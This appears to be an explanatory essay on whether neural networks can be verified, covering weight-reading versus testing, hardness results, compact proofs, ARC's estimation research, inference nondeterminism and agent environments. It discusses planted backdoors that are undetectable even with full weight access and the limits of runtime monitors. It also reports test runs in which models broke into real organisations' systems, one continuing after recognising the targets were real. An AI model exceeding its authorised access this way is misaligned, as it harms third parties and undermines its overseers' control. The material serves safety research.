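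Barak and colleagues did refute a broader version of their conjecture that also covers promise problems, in which an algorithm has to be right only about circuits that meet a stated condition. Their counterexample uses circuits with two parts, a lock and a checker. The lock returns a secret password when given a secret input, and returns 0 otherwise. The checker runs a given program on the secret input and outputs whether the result is the password. The promise is that the circuit contains either the lock or, in its place, a part that always returns 0.

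A reader can copy the code of the first part and give it to the checker, which reveals whether it is the lock. A tester has no code to submit, and she has almost no chance of guessing the secret input. (A circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed size, so the lock's code may be too long for the checker. The actual construction instead provides the secret input in encrypted form and processes encrypted bits one gate at a time. Only the reader knows which gates to ask for.)

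The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

The reader only has to run the circuit gate by gate on encrypted data. She doesn't need to understand it, so her method works even if someone has deliberately made the circuit confusing. If factoring is hard, the construction also fits into a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, which are neurons that jump between 0 and 1 instead of rising gradually as a ReLU neuron does. Even fairly shallow networks would then have properties that someone can find by reading the weights but not by testing the network.

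This does not refute the original Black-Box Hypothesis, because the method may give wrong answers about circuits that don't meet the promise.

### Where reading has a proven advantage

Chapman and Williams study versions of the hypothesis that restrict either the readers, whom they call analysts, or the code they read. The hypothesis is true if the analysts are weak enough, such as polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates. These circuits can't compute parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s).

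Suppose one of these analysts could decide a semantic property that some circuit C has and the always-0 circuit lacks. For any string of bits y, we can write a circuit that returns C(x) if y has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The circuit contains y as constants and computes the parity itself, so we can write it without knowing the parity. The analyst's answer about this circuit would reveal the parity of y, which these analysts can't compute. They therefore can't decide any nontrivial semantic property of circuits with a given number of inputs.

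The argument resembles the proof of Rice's theorem, with parity in place of the halting problem. But it matters little in practice, because anyone with a computer can calculate parity.

Restricting the code gives a more useful result. Chapman and Williams prove that the hypothesis fails for a class of circuits if the class has an efficient satisfiability algorithm and contains small circuits that output 1 on a single key. These circuits make testing slow.

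Single neurons with inputs of 0 or 1 meet both conditions. To find a neuron's highest output, an analyst sets every input with a positive weight to 1 and all the others to 0. This works for any single neuron and takes one pass through the weights, whereas testing a neuron with n inputs can take 2^n queries. This comparison doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

Impagliazzo and colleagues give another example, read-once branching programs. These are flow charts in which each step reads one input bit and no path reads the same bit twice. Some input produces the output 1 exactly when a path leads from the starting box to a box marked 1, and a computer can search for such a path quickly. If a path could read a bit twice, it might require that bit to be 0 at one step and 1 at another. The search would then have to check each path for such contradictions, which makes the general problem hard.

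Reading simple code doesn't always reveal more than running it. If a network with n inputs only multiplies by constants and adds, a tester can learn the function it computes from n + 1 queries. She submits all zeros to find the constant term, then sets one input at a time to 1 to find each weight. Impagliazzo and colleagues mention a similar result for formulas that use only "and" and "or" and contain each of n variables once, such as "(a and b) or c". A tester can reconstruct such a formula with a number of queries roughly proportional to n².

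Reading the weights therefore has a proven advantage when a network is simple enough to search but can still contain a failure that testing would miss. For circuits in general, nobody has proved even a modest advantage. Trying every input to a circuit with n input bits takes 2^n runs. Williams proved that if some algorithm could solve satisfiability for all polynomial-size circuits and beat 2^n by more than a polynomial factor, then some problem in NEXP would have no polynomial-size circuits. Most complexity theorists believe that conclusion, but nobody has proved it despite decades of trying. Algorithms with this speedup already exist for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates.

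*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a proof that, under a cryptographic assumption, some networks can contain planted failures that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data.

### Can reading estimate how often a network fails?

The weights of the key neuron show that exactly one input in 2^100 fails, a rate far too small to measure by testing. Reading the weights can also help to estimate averages in some larger networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates an estimate of the average output of wide feedforward networks with random weights. It works from the weights and takes less computation than sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. The error from sampling shrinks only with the square root of the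 number of runs, so an estimate that is ten times as precise takes 100 times as many runs.

Trained networks remain an open problem for this approach. Training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack, and according to the paper, finding that structure will probably require information about how training went as well as the final weights.

*Weight Oracles* cites a 2020 result in which researchers predicted the performance of trained networks from simple statistics of their weights. The predictions explained at least 98% of the variation in performance between networks. But average performance is easy to measure by running a network, and it reveals little about rare failures.

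### What clean tests establish

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random, runs the network on each and finds no failure. If the network fails on a proportion p of inputs, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With any higher failure rate, the tester would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean tests the limit is 1%, and after 3 million it is one in a million.

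This limit is the same for a network of any size, from a single neuron to a language model with a trillion weights, which no existing verifier could handle. It doesn't conflict with the hardness of counting properties, because the tester isn't finding the exact number of failing inputs. If she already knows that a network fails either on no inputs or on at least 1% of them, 300 random tests are usually enough to find out which. If she knows only that it fails on either no inputs or exactly one, she may need to test nearly all of them.

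The 3/n limit assumes that the tester draws the inputs independently, recognises every failure and tests a fixed network. If engineers find a failure, retrain the network and rerun the same tests, a clean result no longer supports the limit, because they have changed the network until it passed those particular tests. They need a fresh random sample.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from. The neuron with a 100-bit key will almost certainly pass every random test, and it is correct to conclude that it rarely fails on random inputs. But someone who knows the key can make it fail every time.

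Even a very low failure rate can mean many failures if the network handles enough requests. After three million tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be almost one in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail nearly 1,000 times a day. To bring this upper limit below one expected failure a day, the tester would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

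### Checking each output as it appears

A company can also run a monitor while the network is in use. This program checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any output in B with a safe default. It only has to check the current output, so nobody has to work out what the network would do on other inputs.

For the key neuron, the monitor can be a single rule that replaces any output of 1 with 0. The neuron and monitor together then never output 1, whatever the neuron's weights are, and we can prove this for every input by reading only the monitor. The same approach works for much larger networks as long as the monitor can recognise every bad output and the default output is safe.

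These conditions are often hard to meet. A simple program can recognise a command that deletes a file, but it may not be able to tell whether a page of medical advice is dangerous. Developers might use a second neural network to judge the advice, but they would then need to know whether any input makes the first network give bad advice that the second approves. There may also be no safe default. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a pilot on a collision course needs advice.

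Some failures also can't be detected by a monitor at any point during a run. If an agent is supposed to delete a folder eventually, a monitor can stop it from deleting the wrong one. But the monitor can never establish from the run so far that the agent will fail to delete the right one, because the agent might still delete it later. If developers set a deadline, a monitor can check whether the agent has met it.

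Monitoring doesn't predict how often the monitor will have to block an answer. If it replaces half of a chatbot's answers with refusals, the system may be safe, but few people will want to use it. The company can estimate the refusal rate before release with random tests, but the estimate has the same limits as any other test result.

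## Could understanding a trained network's mechanism shorten the search?

The hardness proofs use networks built by hand to be difficult to check. The trained networks that companies want to check might be much easier.

A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be easy on average. A problem is hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of instances drawn from a stated distribution. 3-SAT is NP-complete, but random 3-SAT formulas with few clauses per variable are easy on average. Factoring the product of two large random primes seems to be hard nearly every time.

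To prove anything similar about trained networks, we would first need a mathematical description of the networks that training tends to produce, and nobody has one yet. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists how and why mechanisms form during training among the questions that still need work. So we don't know whether trained networks are easy or hard to check on average.

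But checking one particular network requires only a short proof about that network, not an average-case theorem. A verifier had to check more than a million cases for the sum of 20 copies of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), but anyone who notices that the two terms in each copy are identical can prove in one line that the total is 0. If training leaves regularities like this in a network, people who understand its mechanism might be able to replace an enormous search with a short argument.

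### A short proof about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) carried out the first detailed test of this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are only 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and compare any proof with the models' actual results. The models answer 99.92% of inputs correctly on average.

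Each model has one attention layer with one head, and no ReLU neurons. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 49, 20, 3, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all of the rest, so the model outputs 50. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

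They then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which uses the weights to calculate a lower limit on the model's accuracy over all inputs. The longest runs the model on every input. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. It can certify the input 50, 49, 20, 3 by checking only inputs that keep the largest number and the last number and fill the other places with at most one further value, such as 50, 49, 49, 3 and 50, 20, 20, 3. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

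Still shorter proofs put all the numbers that are well below the largest into one group and assume that the most misleading member of the group is present. They can also replace parts of the model with simple approximations and allow for the error. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
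| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the path that bypasses attention | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. This is good evidence that understanding can shorten a proof. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, those whose simplified description was closer to what the model computes gave better guarantees.

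However, the second strategy leaves about 790,000 inputs uncertified, while the models fail on only about 13,000. Someone who needs to know that no input fails would still have to check the remaining inputs individually, which is possible here only because the model is so small. Grouping the smaller numbers cuts the computation further but lowers the guarantee to 70.2%. Adding the approximations lowers the guarantee again without noticeably reducing the computation in these models. Some of the 102 strategies guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero.

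### Why small errors add up

The attention scores in these models form a 64-by-64 table. One simple pattern, in which the score rises steadily with the number being attended to, accounts for nearly all of it. The next strongest pattern is about 620 times weaker, so subtracting the main pattern from the finished table leaves very little for a proof to deal with.

But computing the finished table means multiplying several matrices, and the shortest proofs are meant to avoid that work. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors would combine in the worst possible way. Their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guaranteed accuracy was useless.

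Suppose 10,000 neurons each add an error of 0.001 to an output, some upwards and some downwards. If the directions are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 10. Proving a tighter limit requires showing why the errors don't all point the same way. Gross and colleagues call such errors "structureless", and suspect that often no short explanation of the cancellation exists.

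Later research has not removed this obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a 2025 study of networks that had learned group operations, a family that includes adding hours on a clock. A more detailed explanation of those networks gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. But researchers had to write a proof by hand for each task, so the 2026 paper looks for a way to generate proofs automatically.

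It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model with one shared list of features. The proof follows the description's error from layer to layer. If a layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most a factor K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error from this layer.

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 in each layer, the limit is 0.01 after one layer and 10.23 after ten.

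Some of the new error arises because several features feed into the same neuron. ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, so a proof can't treat the features separately and add up the results. To reduce this error, the researchers trained crosscoders so that a single feature would dominate each neuron's input. This raised the dominant feature's average share of the input from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's overall error grew by only about 20%.

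The researchers worked mainly with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Their method gives meaningful limits for a single feedforward layer but none for the whole model. In one test, they replaced a feedforward layer's activity with the crosscoder's approximation of it. For the first layer, this preserved more than 90% of the performance that the model would lose without the layer, compared with 13% for the last layer.

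*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge explanations that researchers found by other means. The method is already useful for this, because a poor bound can show how much an explanation leaves out.

### What a list of features leaves out

The same problem affects the plan to list all of a model's features and show that none of them takes part in something dangerous. Researchers usually make such a list with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features chosen from a long dictionary. The sum never matches the activity exactly, so

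activity = listed features + error.

Researchers normally measure this error as an average over ordinary text, but a low average doesn't rule out a large error on some input. For example, if a dictionary omitted the neuron that responds only to a secret 100-bit key, its reconstruction would be perfect on practically any random test but wrong on the one input that causes a failure. A claim about all inputs therefore requires a proven limit on the error for all inputs.

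Finding that limit is also a verification problem. The model and the dictionary are both networks, so we can join them into a larger network that runs both and subtracts one output from the other. In the worst case, bounding this network's output is as hard as bounding any other network's.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verifiers in this way to calculate what they believe are the first formal guarantees for such dictionaries. They considered every version of a sentence in which synonyms replace some of the words, as well as the points between those versions, which correspond to no text. For a typical sentence at layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved that every number in the autoencoder's reconstruction is off by less than 1. An error of 1 would be large, because swapping the synonyms changes the model's own activity by about the same amount.

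The proven limits on the error were larger in later layers. A loose verifier can't fully explain this, because the largest errors Ladner and Althoff found by direct search also grew. When they retrained the dictionary for layer 6 with verification in mind, the proven limit fell by about 90%.

They also tested whether the features stay the same when the wording changes. In their example, an auditor reads a request about growing a pathogen and sees features for the biological meaning of "culture". After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so the auditor would let the request through. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, eight or nine of the 20 strongest features remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, an overlap score of 0.27. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about two remained. The other dictionaries they tested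 were more stable, but all lost features.

Even with the retrained dictionary, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive. The dictionary may not be the cause, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction in 21% of the single-synonym tests, and a faithful description of the model should change when the model's behaviour does.

These guarantees are still far from covering all inputs. Each covers variations of one sentence, and verifiers can't yet track those variations through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff therefore ran the sentences through the model, recorded the activity at each layer, and checked the region around those recordings separately.

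### Finding a mechanism can be hard too

Another approach is to look for a circuit inside the model itself, meaning a small set of its neurons and connections that produces a certain behaviour. This avoids the dictionary's error if somebody can prove that the circuit agrees with the full model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find circuits in image networks that provably agree with the full network throughout a region of inputs.

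In general, however, finding a circuit can be as hard as finding a failure. Suppose we want the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on every input when we set all the other neurons to 0. The network that translates a 3-SAT formula can output 1 if the formula can be satisfied, and always outputs 0 otherwise. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it matches this network exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

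In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that finding the smallest circuit in a feedforward network is NP-hard, even if the circuit has to preserve the output on only one given input. Many versions of the problem remain hard when an approximate answer is enough.

Easier versions of the problem are tractable. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons gives the right answer on some input but a wrong one when we remove them all. If we list the neurons in any order and remove them one by one from the end, some removal must change the answer from right to wrong. We can find such a removal in about ten runs by repeatedly halving the range we search. The neurons left just before it form a working circuit with at least one neuron it can't lose, though hundreds of the others may be unnecessary.

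We can also easily find neurons that are active on every example in one list and on none in another, because we only have to run the examples. These methods can help a researcher form a hypothesis about the mechanism, but they don't prove anything about inputs that nobody has run.

Like the hardness results for verification, these theorems concern the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can always find the smallest circuit. Researchers can still find the mechanism in particular networks, as Gross and colleagues did for their small transformers.

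### Asking for less than a proof

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might in future estimate the typical effect of unexplained errors instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped fund their project, has made this its main line of research.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed a mathematical conjecture behind the approach. The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason.

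The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these has about one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of finding none is roughly e^(−1024), or 10^(−445). Yet a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because it turns the final zeros into ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has it for a reason that somebody could write down briefly.

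Formally, the conjecture is that a polynomial-time algorithm V exists that reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. That version was too easy, because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs without using the advice. Sampling doesn't work for property P, since the inputs that violate it may be too rare to find.

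V needs to reject only 99% of random circuits, so it may accept some circuits that lack property P. This makes the conjecture much weaker than if V had to reject every circuit without P. In that case, the advice would be an ordinary short proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

This weakening matters for safety. One of ARC's examples is a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of violating P, so about 37% of these circuits satisfy P by luck. V has to accept those, and ARC expects that the only advice available for them is that the first n bits don't change. The same advice fits the other 63%, which violate P, so V would probably accept them too. V's acceptance would therefore give a company evidence, but not a guarantee,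 that a network has no failures.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC suspects that, if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove it. ARC also says it might lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false for reasons that concern explanations. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an additional assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

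Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They proved that wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Tanh meets both conditions, but ordinary ReLU meets the second only if a constant is subtracted from it. Such networks could take the place of the random reversible circuits in the original conjecture.

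### Estimating rare failures

If we give up on proof, we can ask how likely a failure is for a given distribution of inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why knowing the mechanism might help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10^(−18). Random testing would need about 10^18 runs to measure that probability, but roughly three million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

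The estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If one hidden trigger caused all three, the chance of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore wants to base the claim of independence on the network's structure. It does not consider a pattern in test results sufficient, because the network may behave differently on untested inputs.

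The group first tried estimates of this kind on small language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways to estimate how often a model picks a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for over-representing them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token.

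*Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, a set of slides, describes a version of activation extrapolation that records the model's scores for all tokens on a sample of inputs. The method splits each set of scores into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand runs give a million combinations. It then counts the combinations in which the rare token would score highest. This is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

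Both approaches did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best. This is a mixed result for predicting failures from a mechanism, because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, and it could miss a failure triggered by a secret key.

The newest method for language models also runs the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample many responses from a model and regularly shift computation towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They use the model's internal activity to choose these responses. In safety-related tests on small and large models, this method estimated the event's probability more efficiently and reliably than direct sampling.

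ARC has moved to simpler networks, where it can calculate estimates from the weights alone, without running the networks. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. For the same inputs, the average output of the absolute-value network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is twice that, about 0.798.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extends this calculation to whole networks with random weights. The method works through the network one layer at a time, tracking each neuron's average, how the neurons vary together, and further quantities called cumulants that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. This is much as a verifier passes intervals through a network, except that the method gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

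The method does especially well on rare events. In one experiment, the networks had 256 neurons per layer and output 1 only when a final value exceeded 3. The computing budget was equal to 5,695 random runs, too few for sampling to usefully estimate probabilities well below one in 5,695. The new method's typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695, and it beat every alternative in the comparison until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

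Mechanistic estimation's advantage over sampling shrinks in deeper networks. When estimating average outputs, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, the programs often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms.

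The larger gap is between random and trained networks. Training can make particular departures from a bell curve important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track. A simple bell curve can be badly wrong even for the neuron with the 100-bit key. On random inputs, the number of wrong bits has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A bell curve with these values gives a chance of about 10^(−23) that no bits are wrong, but the true chance is 2^(−100), about ten million times smaller. The estimate is too high here, but it could just as easily be too low for another network.

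ARC hopes to supply the missing information as advice, like the string π in its conjecture. The conjecture is only that good advice exists, and finding it from the finished weights alone may be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe some form of obfuscation can rewrite any program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were obfuscated in this way, analysing them would be no better than testing the network on inputs.

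The group therefore wants to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. It conjectures that the recording never needs to take much longer than the training. If that is right, the company that trains a model could build an explanation that nobody could recover from the weights later. This is still a plan. In the same essay, ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

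## What besides the weights decides whether a model fails?

A company would be unable to predict some of its language model's failures even if research on mechanisms succeeded completely and gave it a perfect description of the function f that the model computes. With that description, the company could find out at once, for any set X of inputs and any set B of bad outputs, whether some input in X leads to an output in B.

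### Defining a failure

A few inequalities define B for the aircraft networks, but for a chatbot people want B to contain harmful or deceptive text, and neither "harmful" nor "deceptive" has an agreed formal definition. Deception is especially hard to define because the same sentence, such as "The meeting is at three", can be honest or deceptive depending on when the meeting is and what the speaker believes.

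A verifier therefore needs a substitute, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a second network that scores text for harm. If the second network gives a dangerous answer a low score, the verifier could correctly prove that the model never produces high-scoring text, and the model could still give that answer.

The same text can be harmless to one reader and harmful to another, so better scoring would not solve the whole problem. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) studied this with advice on health and money. In one example, a user asks how to lose weight without going to a gym or buying an expensive diet plan. The model recommends eating a bit less, walking more, and checking weight once or twice a week and waist size every two weeks. This is sensible advice for most adults, but if the user is a 17-year-old who has only recently regained a healthy weight after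 anorexia, tracking her weight and cutting her portions could trigger a relapse.

The question is the same in both cases, so the model receives the same input x and can return the same output f(x). The harm also depends on the user's circumstances, which the model never sees. No choice of B gets both cases right. If B contains the answer, the verifier counts useful advice as a failure, and if B leaves it out, the verifier misses the harm to the 17-year-old. A company could require every answer about dieting to begin with a question about eating disorders, which might protect both readers. But somebody would have to think of that rule, and of similar rules for every other subject. (The answer in the example does mention a history of disordered eating, but only at the very end.)

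Kempermann and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used another language model to rate their safety from 1 to 7. The same answers scored about 5 when this judge had no information about the user, but about 3 when it was given a profile of a highly vulnerable user. Part of the drop may come from the judge's instructions, which allowed it to take off a point for highly vulnerable users, and the researchers did not check its ratings against a large set of human ones. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question, so that the model could adapt its answer, did not fully close the gap.

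A specification can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines a model that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The help seems harmless, but if a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a very similar interaction, the same answer could be dangerous. Großmann argues that people should judge a system against a target they fixed in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. That makes the specification testable, but a system can meet it and still cause harm.

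### Running the model

At each step, a language model's weights determine a score for every token in its vocabulary, but the surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens.

Suppose a safe token has a 99% probability at temperature 1 and a harmful one has 1%, a ratio of 99 to 1. A temperature of T raises this ratio to the power 1/T. At temperature 2 the ratio falls to about 10 to 1, and the harmful token appears about 9% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the ratio is 9,801 to 1, and the harmful token appears about once in 10,000 tries. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the harmful one never appears.

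Software often discards improbable tokens as well. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company keeps only the most probable tokens, typically up to a combined probability of 0.99 or 0.999. At temperature 1, a limit of 0.99 would remove the harmful token in the example, but 0.999 would keep it. The weights contain neither the temperature nor this limit.

The weights also don't contain the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's messages. The system prompt is part of the input, so a perfect description of f covers every possible system prompt. But predicting what a particular chatbot will do requires knowing which one the company uses. A proof that covers only inputs beginning with one system prompt no longer applies when the company rewrites that prompt.

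Even when all these settings stay the same, the output can vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. The temperature was 0, so every answer should have been the same, but there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

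The variation starts with rounding. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but their sums depend on the order of addition in the same way.

Thinking Machines found that other people's traffic can change the answer a user gets from a model. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. The software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding. Usually this makes no visible difference, but if two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding can decide which one comes first, and every later token then depends on a different text. This differs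 from the common explanation, which is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order.

Both birthplaces given for Feynman are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but the same effect could decide whether a model produces a safe token or a harmful one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors changes the answers. In models that reason step by step, small rounding differences near the start can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

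Engineers can remove the variation that comes from batches. When Thinking Machines made the order of the sums independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This method is slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

These differences also matter for verifiers, whose proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for the network as a computer runs it. That network's output can depend on the hardware, the precision, the order of operations and the batch size, and they expect a sound verifier would need strong assumptions about all four. A fixed order of operations would help, because the verifier could follow the same order.

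Faulty software can cause larger errors. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic attributes the problems to its infrastructure alone. One bug sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could remove the most probable token from consideration, depending on unrelated details, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Someone with a perfect description of f could have predicted the answers that Anthropic intended, but would also have had to analyse the server software to predict the actual ones.

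### Replies from the outside world

When a model works as an agent, its outputs affect the world, and the world's response becomes part of its next input. If hₜ is everything the model has read and written by step t, the model's next action is

yₜ = f(hₜ),

and the next input hₜ₊₁ consists of hₜ, the action yₜ and the reply eₜ that comes back. The reply might be a web page, an error message or an email from a customer. A perfect description of f gives yₜ for any history, but it doesn't give eₜ.

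If an agent can receive any of ten replies at each step, there are 10^20 possible histories after 20 steps. Someone who knows f can work out what the agent would do in any of them, but they also need a model of the world to know which ones are likely. This is true even of a short task with little memory, where the agent is far from Turing-complete.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which people were wrong about the environment. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation. The runs involved three models and three organisations. Each model's task was to find a secret piece of information on a simulated network, a standard exercise called capture the flag. Several of the facts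 that turned the exercise into a real breach lay outside the weights:

- The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, knew this.
- In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain.
- The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the secret.
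- The tests ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public models. Anthropic says these would have blocked the behaviour.

A perfect description of f could have revealed what each model would do if real systems replied to it. But the people running the tests believed that the network was closed, so they had little reason to check that case. The text of a run might not have shown whether the systems were real, because designers make simulated targets look realistic. A closed network could have sent the same replies, and the model's same actions would then have harmed nobody.

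The weights still mattered, because the three models behaved differently when there were signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped, but only after breaking into a real system. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

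Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It is judging its own products, and its judgement also depends on the specification. Much of what the models did was acceptable if B contains only actions that depart from the assigned task, but all six runs were failures if B contains any unauthorised access to a real system.

### Guarantees that cover every environment

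As long as the software runs the model correctly, the environment can affect the model's outputs only through its inputs. A property that holds for every text that fits in the context window therefore holds whatever users write, whatever tools return and whichever system prompt the company chooses. One example is the guarantee that no text makes a model issue a delete command.

The drawback is that the guarantee must also hold for inputs that never occur. Nearly all the texts that fit in a context window are meaningless strings of tokens that no user or tool will send. If even one of them makes the model issue the command, the guarantee is false, so developers would have to find and remove failures that make no practical difference.

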